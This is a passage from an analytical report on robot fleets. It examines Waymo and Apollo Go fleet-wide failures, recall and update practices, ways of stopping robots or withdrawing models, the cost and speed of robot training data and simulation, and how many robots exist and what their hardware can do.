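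The flood recall shows how quickly a company can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April 2026, then drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its whole fleet of 3,791 cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. If a human taxi driver had made this mistake, at most that one driver would have learned from it.

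Waymo could act so quickly because it only changed the cars' maps and the weather conditions in which they could operate, without training the cars to do anything new. Such restrictions take hours to impose, but training a system to operate safely without them can take months, and in early May Waymo was still working on the final remedy. The restrictions weren't enough, and about two weeks after the recall the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, as SFist (2026) reported, further trouble with cars driving into floods.

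The freeway recalls show that a fast update is not necessarily a good one. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, and by 29 June every driverless car had new software.

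The update reached every car within two weeks, but it did not permanently fix the problem in any of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It did so because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

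Even so, central repair is a large safety benefit. No one has to visit the cars, and the operator knows which version each one is running. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed a recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had already corrected that fault across the fleet. Copying software also spreads good driving. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the claim is roughly right, each new car starts with the skill behind that record.

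These advantages depend on who owns the machines. If a company has sold ten thousand household robots, some owners may decline an update and others may keep the robot offline, so a known fault could remain in those robots for years.

### The arithmetic of failing together

To see what a common-mode failure does to a fleet, suppose that each of 1,000 robots has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail on the same day is

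0.001¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰

which will never happen. If the whole risk comes from one defect that they share, all 1,000 fail together with probability 0.001, or about once every three years.

| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
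| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

The average is the same in both columns, so an operator who tracks only the average can't tell these fleets apart. The fleet with the shared defect even looks better on most days, because nothing goes wrong.

Real fleets lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe them with a "beta factor", β, the share of a machine's failure probability p that comes from causes common to all the machines. For N machines,

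P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᴺ

With 1,000 robots the second term is practically zero, which leaves βp. If a tenth of the risk is shared, all the robots fail together about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. Buying more robots doesn't lower this figure, but it does protect against problems such as worn joints, flat batteries and the hardware faults in the 96-robot study.

The cars in a fleet can share a defect without all failing at once. The school-bus fault was in 3,067 cars, but it appeared only when a car met a stopped bus, so the incidents were spread over about eight weeks. Many cars fail at once only when something also triggers the fault in all of them at the same time, as happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

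### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a junction with dark lights as one where all traffic must stop and take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

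This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, and hundreds of them sent requests for help to the same staff. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first few hours brought little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number. Staff answered late, and some cars stood still at junctions in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

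A queue like this can grow quickly even if the staff are only slightly too few. If a requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer s, the number waiting after t minutes is (a − s)t. For example, if 25 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 20, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour. (Waymo has not published its real numbers.) The next car to send a request will then wait seven and a half minutes, even though nothing has broken in any of the cars.

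The filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not go on without outside help. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of them. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove away by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. SFCTA says the robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

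City infrastructure failed first, and the remote staff couldn't keep up with the cars' requests. Shared software connected the two failures, because every car followed the same rule about when to ask remote staff for help and wait. The mobile network's role is less certain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had also gone down, but Waymo blames the volume of requests.

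The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that clearing such a jam would require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that companies in this industry manage their queues badly, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's own remedies are consistent with this account, since they treat the power cut as one event for the fleet instead of hundreds of separate problems. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

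### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads because of a problem in the company's own system. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Nobody was hurt, though videos showed that other drivers had run into the back of some of the cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

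The police described a "system failure", and a recorded message in that passenger's car cited a "network issue". In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang quotes Tongji University professor Zhu Xichan, who thought that the connection between the cars and the company's servers had probably failed and that the driving software itself was sound. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return, describes a large cloud failure and says that the company had still not published the cause in September. It also repeats an industry insider's guess that the cars ran a safety check and stopped as designed.

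These explanations are compatible, because the cars may have lost access to their servers and then stopped, as their designers intended. Stopping is often the safest response to a fault in one car, but a hundred cars stopping in live traffic create a hazard, and passengers on an elevated road can't simply get out and walk. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

Apollo Go was out of service in Wuhan for about four months and then came back only in some outer districts. A few weeks after the stoppage, Beijing suspended new permits for the whole industry (Gioino, 2026), so competitors whose cars had kept running also had to wait for new permits. Beijing resumed issuing them in July, after a safety review described in DIGITIMES's *百度事故後完成安全審查 中國恢復核發Robotaxi營運許可* (2026).

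### Weaknesses that outsiders could use

A fleet can also share a security weakness. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells some of the most widely used robot dogs and humanoids. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that one of its older robot dogs had an undocumented remote-access service. That September, they disclosed a weakness in the wireless set-up of several newer models, including a humanoid. The weakness could give an outsider full control of a robot, which could then affect others nearby. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out as updates.

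Distance gives some protection against a weakness that works only at close range, but not against an attack through the update channel. Anyone who controlled both the channel and the signing key could in principle reach every robot that accepts updates signed with that key. They could change how the robots move, turn off safety limits that exist only in software, or collect camera and microphone data. They could also block later updates, including any that would fix the problem. With hosted inference, a compromised server could have many of the same effects on the robots connected to it.

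An update channel could spread an attack through a fleet, but it is also the quickest way to stop one. Cutting robots off from updates isn't a good answer, because an isolated robot keeps every weakness it had when it was disconnected. Operators can make the channel harder to misuse by requiring several people to approve a release, keeping the signing key on a separate machine, and sending even urgent updates to a few robots first.

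### What the rules on updates require

UN Regulation No. 156 is the main international rule on vehicle software updates. It came into force in January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing updates before it can get approval for a vehicle type that receives them. The system must record which software each vehicle has, check that an update is compatible with the vehicle, and protect the update from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

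Before each update, the regulation requires the manufacturer to assess whether the update affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to them. An interaction like the one behind the school-bus fault could still get through, because the manufacturer makes the assessment and nobody at Waymo expected the new predictions to have that effect.

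Neither of the big stoppages took place under the UN regulation. The United States doesn't apply it. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and defective ones are recalled. China has its own, similar standard. The UN regulation also covers only road and farm vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid in a warehouse. Its requirements are about software in the vehicle, so they don't fit well with a robot whose policy runs on someone else's server.

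### One robot, a fleet or a model

People use "switching it off" for three different actions.

| Action | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off one robot | That machine, and any copy of the model on it | All the other robots |
| Stopping a fleet | All of one operator's robots | The same model in training or in other fleets |
| Withdrawing a model | Every copy that the developer controls | The robots, with another model, and any copies held by others |

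A person standing next to a robot can usually switch it off. In San Francisco, police or firefighters disengaged two Waymo cars and moved them by hand.

An operator can stop a fleet from a control room. Waymo did this that evening by telling its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Alt and colleagues worry that people would have to go to each robot in person. People did have to do that for at least 63 retrievals, but a command was enough for most of the fleet. A command only works if the robots have a working connection, which the cars in Wuhan may have lost, and somewhere safe to stop.

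Regulators can also stop a fleet by withdrawing permission. The California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then one of Waymo's rivals, with immediate effect, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). An order can also be narrower and still have effects outside the regulator's territory. After California's freeway ban of November 2026, Waymo paused freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Such orders don't switch anything off themselves, so they work only if the company obeys.

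Withdrawing a model is the most thorough of the three and the hardest to complete. The developer needs a replacement, and the previous version will do only if it lacks the fault. The school-bus fault arrived with one release, so an earlier version without it existed. The flood and freeway recalls covered software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had no obvious version to return to and had to restrict the cars while it wrote a new one.

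The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer at once. That would be the fastest way to stop a dangerous model, but it would also halt robots doing useful work, some perhaps in the middle of a task. When anyone can download a model's weights, as with Black Forest Labs' robot model, the developer can publish a better version and ask people to use it, but can't delete the copies they already have.

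Premise 4 is therefore true of the machine and mostly false of the software that runs it. A broken wrist affects only one robot, but a bad release, an overloaded help desk or a lost server can affect hundreds in an evening. A good fix can reach thousands within days. An operator can slow the spread of both faults and fixes by releasing versions in stages or by running different versions in different parts of the fleet, but this leaves some robots with a known fault for longer.

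## Which physical limits slow what robot models can learn?

A finished skill can reach thousands of robots in days, but someone has to develop it first. According to Premise 5, developing a skill is slow and costly because robots learn in the physical world. Most people who train robots would agree that this has been true so far, but they disagree about how long it will remain true.

### Why robot data is scarce

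Language models began with a huge stock of text that people had already written, nearly all of it for reasons other than training models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the internet. The research group Epoch AI put the accessible stock of good text at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024, a thousand times as much. Potter points out that robots have no comparable public stock of training data.

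Training a robot policy requires recordings that pair camera footage with the robot's movements. An ordinary video of someone folding a shirt contains no record of robot movements. Videos also tend to show the wrong activities. Roboticists at USC note that people post what is interesting, while the jobs they want robots to do are mostly dull.

Developers therefore have to make their own data, usually by recording teleoperation (steering a robot by remote control). These recordings match what the robot can physically do. But the operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. In The Robot Report, Pathak, the chief executive of Skild AI, which makes models for many kinds of robot, rates the quality of teleoperation data very highly but says it is slow to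 capture and not very diverse.

### What an hour of data costs

An hour of robot data takes more than an hour of work. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) reports that two operators spent four eight-hour days recording 600 demonstrations, which came to 24 hours of data. That is about 2.7 hours of work for each hour of data. Preparation, breaks and putting the objects back took up much of the remaining time. Robot hands with fingers are the hardest to steer because the operator has to coordinate many joints and fine contacts at once (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*).

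Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, estimate that the labour for one hour of data costs $290 in North America, and cite a quote of $117 for teleoperation in China. At those prices, 100,000 hours would cost $29 million in North America or $11.7 million in China. A large AI company could afford that, but few university laboratories could.

The robot itself costs much less than the people. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates about $60,000 for a complete one-arm system and $800 for its lifetime electricity. At the paper's figures of 200 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, $800 pays for 20,000 hours of running, so the arm costs about $3 an hour if it lasts that long. Collecting 100,000 hours would wear out five arms, before counting repairs.

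Hardware is also getting cheaper. Plappert (2026), in *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, describes a tabletop system with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and remote control for under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The system Plappert worked with at OpenAI around 2019 cost roughly ten times as much. But a cheaper arm saves little if it still needs its own operator, so having one person watch several robots helps more. *Zetta-RSR* describes one operator supervising four robots, and the fleet of 96 robots practised without anyone steering, though people still had to reset the scenes.

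### A simple model of learning time

The following formula is only an illustration, but it separates the delays that more robots can shorten from those they can't:

T = L + E / (N × u)

T is the time needed to learn a skill. E is the hours of experience required, N is the number of robots, and u is the share of time they are usefully running. L is the delay that adding robots cannot shorten.

Suppose a skill needs 100,000 hours of experience. One robot running nonstop would take 11.4 years to collect it, and 1,000 robots would take 100 hours. Real robots spend much of their time idle. If each operator in *Zetta-RSR* had one robot, each robot recorded useful data for 37.5% of an eight-hour shift, or 12.5% of a 24-hour day. The last column of the table adds a 30-day wear test after data collection.

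| Robots | Nonstop (u = 1) | One shift a day (u = 0.125) | One shift a day, then a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 years | 91 years | 91 years |
| 100 | 42 days | 333 days | 363 days |
| 1,000 | 4.2 days | 33 days | 63 days |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |

Going from 1,000 robots to 10,000 makes collection ten times faster but cuts the total in the last column by less than half. A thousand grippers running for 43 minutes each add up to a month of use, but each gripper has only 43 minutes of wear. Engineers can wear out a part faster by loading it more heavily, but they then have to assume that it would fail the same way under normal use.

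Using more robots can shorten the testing needed to detect rare failures, but not failures that develop slowly. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 1,000 robots can complete in 30 hours.

L also includes steps that have to happen in order. Skild AI says in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* that its model took a week to cook its first egg and another two months to do it reliably with different eggs and set-ups. It also says the last 5% of performance takes far more effort than the first 95%. More robots and kitchens might have shortened those two months, but engineers usually have to see how one version fails before they can improve the next.

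The formula treats every hour of experience as equally useful, but some hours teach a robot more than others. Skild AI says that once a robot can reliably open a bottle cap, thousands more recordings of the same movement may add little. A thousand robots doing one job in one hall may therefore add much less to E than the same robots would in different homes.

### Collecting movements without robots

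A person can also record movements with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it, without buying a robot, and can do so in any home or shop. The Chinese company Xiaomi used such grippers to gather most of the data for the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The title mentions over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, almost none of which come from robots. Another AI model took about two weeks to write descriptions of all the recordings.

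Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, including more than 7,200 from its own robots, to adapt it to robot arms and ordinary instructions. To measure how much the gripper recordings helped, the company trained versions of the model on different amounts of them, up to about 20,000 hours. It tested these versions on real robots in unfamiliar rooms, with four tasks that the robot data had covered, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag. Overall success was 26% without gripper recordings, 53% with an eighth of them and 75% with all.

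The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22, with only six of those coming from the last doubling. Xiaomi sees no sign that the gains are about to stop, but each additional point takes more data. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes tasks needing precision or memory, the finished model succeeded only 13.9% of the time, though that was well above the 8.8% of the next-best model in Xiaomi's comparison.

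The large data set made new skills easier to add. With 36 hours of recordings across four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, the model succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each model had only ten attempts per task.

### Learning from videos of people

Video of people working needs neither a robot nor a special gripper, and much of it already exists. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with about 104,000 hours of first-person video, 87% of it from the internet, and kept 50,000 hours after removing stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nothing was happening. The position of each wrist stands in for the position of a robot's gripper, and the distance between thumb and index finger shows how far the gripper should open.

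Ma and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of this video, then gave each version 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. The hardest test changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height. Success was 7.7% without human video, 21.5% with 100 hours and 42.9% with 50,000. The results roughly follow

success rate = a + b log₁₀ H

where H is the number of hours of video, and a and b are constants. Between 100 and 50,000 hours, b is about eight percentage points. Each further eight points would therefore take ten times as much video, and reaching 90% in this way would take tens of billions of hours.

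Developers can improve on that line, however, because better methods can raise performance far faster than collecting more of the same data. Ma and colleagues used the same 50,000 hours but changed the training, for example by adding wrist cameras, and reached 68.9% under similar conditions. A different model, which also learned from robots and received a picture of the desired result, reached 84.6%.

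The variety of tasks in the training data also matters. The researchers compared 100 hours of data covering 62 tasks with 100 hours covering 2,288, and did the same at larger sizes, up to a 5,000-hour set that both series shared. Success rose more steeply in the series that began with fewer tasks. Since both series ended at the same point, the narrower sets must have led to less success than the same number of hours of more varied data.

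When each model also received demonstrations of the test tasks, 500 to 5,000 hours of human video produced better results than the same amount of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data, scoring 25.9% against 22.4% in the hardest test. At 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly better when the scenes changed.

Robot data mattered more when the robot had to work without demonstrations of the task. A model trained only on human data can't control a robot until it has also been trained on some robot data. Increasing the robot data from about 2,000 to 14,600 hours raised success on the simulated tasks from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding 45,900 hours of human video then raised it to only 13.9%. The video may have seemed less useful partly because it was added second, after the robot data had produced the easiest gains. On 20 real tasks, adding the video raised success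 from 20.0% to 30.5%, so the model still failed most of the time.

Lee and colleagues try to close the gap by editing the videos. Their software replaces the person's arms and hands with the robot's, and a second model estimates the joint movements that would produce the new video. On two robots with fingers, this raised average success from 2.1% to 60.0% on tasks that nobody had demonstrated by teleoperation. Training with the edited videos also worked as well as training only on teleoperated recordings, at about a third of the collection cost. The software had first learned from teleoperated recordings of simpler tasks on the same robots.

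Far more human video is on the way. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that Nvidia has released a tenth of a million-hour collection. O'Shei thinks that collecting that much data by teleoperation would take decades. If each robot collected data 12.5% of the time, as in the table, 40 robots would need about 23 years, but 1,000 robots could do it in 11 months. Paying their operators would cost $117 million to $290 million by Zhang and colleagues' figures, so cost may be a bigger obstacle than time.

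### Running faster than the clock

A simulator can run many copies of a scene at once, and each can run faster than real time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* presents a driving simulator that generates 42 years of experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics chips. A policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of this simulated driving, without any human driving data, beat earlier systems on three benchmarks.

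Simulation also works well for walking. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that a virtual copy of Figure's humanoid attempted to walk millions of times, after which the real robot could walk too. The manufacturer knows its own robot's shape and weight, and software can easily tell whether the robot has fallen.

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes training the company's S1 model to play simulated football against recent versions of itself, with goals as its only objective. The model played for 140 simulated years, which is about 1.2 million hours, or twelve times the experience in the table's example. It learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender and shield the ball. Skild AI then transferred the policy to a real humanoid, which played against people.

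Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model first practised dribbling and kicking, with a human example and a separate reward for each drill, so it did not learn football entirely from nothing. Skild AI hasn't published how long the training took, how much computing it used or how it moved the policy to the real robot. Nor has it shown that self-play improves the work it sells. Its evidence is mainly video, and the company warns elsewhere that a successful clip looks the same whether the robot succeeds 5% or 99% of the time.

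*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which a miniature humanoid from Google DeepMind learned to play one-on-one football. Skild AI's result extends this to a larger robot and a model that was not built only for football.

### Simulating household work

Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, because someone has to rebuild each new scene and write a test for success. Zhang and colleagues give this work to a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software. The agent uses a description of the task and one short recording of the robot in the real scene to build a simulated scene and write a program that performs the task. A separate judge checks the results using rules the agent can't read. A video model then makes the simulated images look like the robot's real camera images.

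In tests on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, policies trained only on simulated data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, and policies trained on as many teleoperated recordings succeeded in 84. With a new tablecloth and coloured light, the simulation-trained policies scored 87 and the others 46. The simulation's appearance was a bigger problem here than its physics. Without the video model's realistic images, policies trained on simulated data succeeded in only 26 trials in the original scene and 21 in the altered one.

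The average cost per recording for N recordings is

c = ($21 + $5) / N + $0.80

The agent's work on a new task costs $21, setting up the realistic images costs $5, and each recording then costs 80 cents. For a hundred recordings, that averages $1.06 each, or $107 per hour of data, only slightly less than the Chinese quote for teleoperation. So simulation can reduce the need for robots and operators without saving much money, at least when each recording needs realistic video and a check.

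Simulation can produce demonstrations much faster than teleoperation. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), teleoperation took about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, while simulation took 3.6 seconds. The software first needed about 25 minutes to rebuild the scene and plan the movement, so simulation takes longer for a few demonstrations but much less time for thousands. Both methods needed the same half-hour to set up the robot.

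### Contact, soft materials and touch

Simulators are least reliable when a robot presses on something. When two hard objects meet, the force between them can jump from zero to a high value almost instantly, so a tiny error in position can cause a large error in force. Soft materials pose a different problem. Cloth, for example, can bend anywhere and fold over itself in countless ways.

Friction is a good example of what a camera can't measure. Suppose two fingers hold a full paper cup of mass m, each pressing with force F. The cup stays up if

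F ≥ mg / (2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is a measure of how well the surfaces grip. For a cup of 300 grams, the fingers have to press with about 3 newtons if μ is 0.5, but more than 7 if the cup is wet and μ is 0.2. The two grips may look the same on video. Lee and colleagues make this point about human demonstrations, which show the shape of the hand but not how firmly it holds on.

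Developers often deal with this by varying friction and mass in the simulator, so the policy learns to cope with a range of values. Zhang and colleagues do so because a short recording doesn't reveal either quantity. But a grip that is safe for the most slippery cup may crush the weakest one. A robot with touch sensors could learn to feel the cup slipping and adjust its grip, but most of the recordings described in this section contain no touch data.

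Soft materials can be simulated to some extent, and Zhang and colleagues included them in their five tasks. But before the agent writes a program for a task, it has to confirm that the simulator can reproduce the necessary skill, and Zhang's team has ready-made checks only for cloth. For other skills, somebody first has to compare the simulator with the real material.

### Will scale be enough?

Vedder argues for scale in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Language models first imitated large amounts of text and then improved by trial and error, and Vedder expects robots to do the same. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" and does not think imitation alone will make robots reliable. People can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. Vedder proposes taking real situations into a conventional simulator, letting the model practise there, and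 bringing the result back to the robot.

*When Bits Hit Atoms* argues that for any problem involving the physical world, the point of contact with it will "always" be what holds progress back. Its reasons are that more computing doesn't make physical processes run faster, nobody can reset the real world after a failed attempt, and building hardware, collecting data and testing all take real time.

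Skild AI expects self-play to take robots far beyond human ability, but it also says "there is no substitute" for deployment. It sells robot software to more than 60 customers, so it has a commercial reason to stress what only customers' sites can provide. Its reasoning is still plausible, because laboratory researchers can't foresee every way a factory will rearrange a workstation or a supplier will change a part.

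The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Vedder's method also starts and ends in reality. The main question is how much of the experience has to be real. If r is that share, and a simulator produces S hours of experience per hour, the formula becomes

T = L + rE / (N × u) + (1 − r)E / S

Suppose again that a skill needs 100,000 hours of experience, and that ten robots collect data for 12.5% of the day. If 1% of the experience has to be real, the robots need 33 days to collect it. If half has to be real, they need 4.6 years. At the speed of the driving simulator, the simulated part takes less than 20 minutes either way, though simulating hands and cloth would be slower. A faster simulator would therefore save little time, but a more accurate one could save years by lowering r.

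The value of r varies greatly with the skill. It was close to zero for the walking humanoid and for OmniAct's simple pick-and-place tasks. It is probably much higher for gripping wet, soft or fragile things, though nobody has measured it. "Always" is therefore too strong, but the essay is right about L, because even if r falls to zero, developers still have to test the policy on real machines, and some of those tests can't be rushed.

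### Which delays remain

| What slows learning | Do more robots help? | Does simulation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hours needed | Yes, if someone pays for the robots and staff | Yes, where the simulator is accurate |
| Labour for steering and resets | No, unless one person can look after several robots | Yes, but someone or something has to build and check the scenes |
| Too little variety | Yes, if the robots work in different places | Partly, since developers have to think of the variations |
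| Rare failures | Yes | Only for failures the simulator can reproduce |
| Unknown friction, softness and touch | Yes, with the right sensors | Not without real measurements |
| Slow effects, such as a month's wear | No | Only if engineers already understand the effect |
| Improvements that depend on earlier tests | No | Partly, because each round is shorter |

The part of premise 5 about learning is true of a single robot but much less true of a company with a fleet, a simulator and a large collection of human video. Such a company can avoid most of the waiting by spending money, but it still has to run slow tests and go through the rounds of trial and correction that make a skill reliable. These delay a skill's first release by weeks or months, but the company doesn't have to repeat them for each robot that receives a copy.

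## Which physical limits cap what robots can do in the world?

An operator can copy a finished policy to another robot in minutes, provided the other robot exists. The physical work that a model can do in a day is roughly

W = N × h × w

where N is the number of robots it can use, h is the hours each one works and w is the work each does per hour. Better software can raise h and w as soon as the robots install it. It can raise N only while suitable machines are waiting for a better model, and after that somebody has to build more.

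### How many robots are there?

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 for all of 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Few humanoids existed before 2025, so the world probably has between 50,000 and 60,000.

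Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated just over 22,000, while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The firms may disagree about which machines are humanoids, since some have wheels instead of legs.

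Other kinds of robot are far more common. The table's figure for industrial robots comes from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many wheeled robots, drones and robot dogs factories made in 2025. Amazon announced its own total in mid-2025, and Waymo's comes from its latest recall.

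| Kind of robot | Number | Could it run a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million made in 2025 | Hardly any have an arm |
| Drones | 16 million made in 2025 | Some could, but they carry little and can't handle much |
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use in 2025 | Many could, after changes to their equipment |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | About 1 million in 2025 | Most only move shelves or carts |
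| Robot dogs | 81,000 made in 2025 | Yes, mainly to walk around and inspect things |
| Humanoids | Over 38,000 shipped in January–September 2026 | Yes |
| Waymo's cars | 4,488 in November 2026 | They run a learned model already, but can only drive |

Most of the large stock of industrial robots would need new equipment before they could run a general model. An industrial arm can in principle do many jobs, and π0.7 has folded shirts with a pair of them. But most of these arms repeat one programmed movement, in one place, with a gripper made for one part. A factory would have to add cameras, a different gripper and a connection to a suitable computer, and it would lose the work that the arm does now.

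Humanoids suit a general model better, but few of them do ordinary work yet. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 went to shows, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. TechNode (2026) instead reports that over 70% of humanoids went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may include robots rented out to dance at parties.

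### Hands and touch

A humanoid's hands limit which of a person's jobs it can do. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes comparisons from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry nine and the well-known five-fingered Shadow hand could carry four. The gap in touch is wider, since a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and the two robot hands in the comparison had 17 and 94 sensors. These are not the newest hands, and the best ones in 2026 may do better.

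The magazine concludes that even perfect software could not make today's robots do everything people do by hand. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, disagrees about how much this matters. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories could also mount a tool on a robot's arm instead of having a hand hold it.

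If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job. But a person's failure doesn't prove that the hardware is inadequate. The 96-robot fleet's policy packed phones far more reliably than people steering the same kind of robot, so the grippers could do more than the operators' results suggested.

Better software can make a simple robot gripper do a surprising amount, but it can't detect a lump under cloth without a sensor in the gripper. Inference Magazine describes projects under ARIA, a British research agency, to develop electronic skins and artificial muscles, and expects AI to speed up their design. Someone would still have to make samples in a laboratory and test whether a skin survives a month of hard use.

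### Weight, heat and speed

Most robots move their joints with electric motors, which get hot when they hold a load. To hold a mass m at a horizontal distance r from the shoulder, a motor and its gears have to supply a torque (turning force) of

τ = mgr

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Ten kilograms at 60 centimetres needs about 59 newton-metres, before counting the weight of the arm itself. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Twice the load therefore means four times the heat. A larger motor copes better but adds weight, which the other joints then have to carry.

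A good policy can reduce the torque and heat in a robot's motors without new parts. Holding the same load 30 centimetres from the shoulder instead of 60 takes half the torque and produces a quarter of the heat. But no policy can make the robot lift more than its motors and frame can bear.

The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm that moves twice as fast hits a bystander with four times the energy. Robots near people therefore have to move slowly or stay light. Better perception helps, because a robot that reliably notices people needs to slow down only when someone is close.

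### Batteries and breakdowns

Figure's humanoid runs for about five hours on a charge. If a robot runs for r hours and then charges for c hours, it can work

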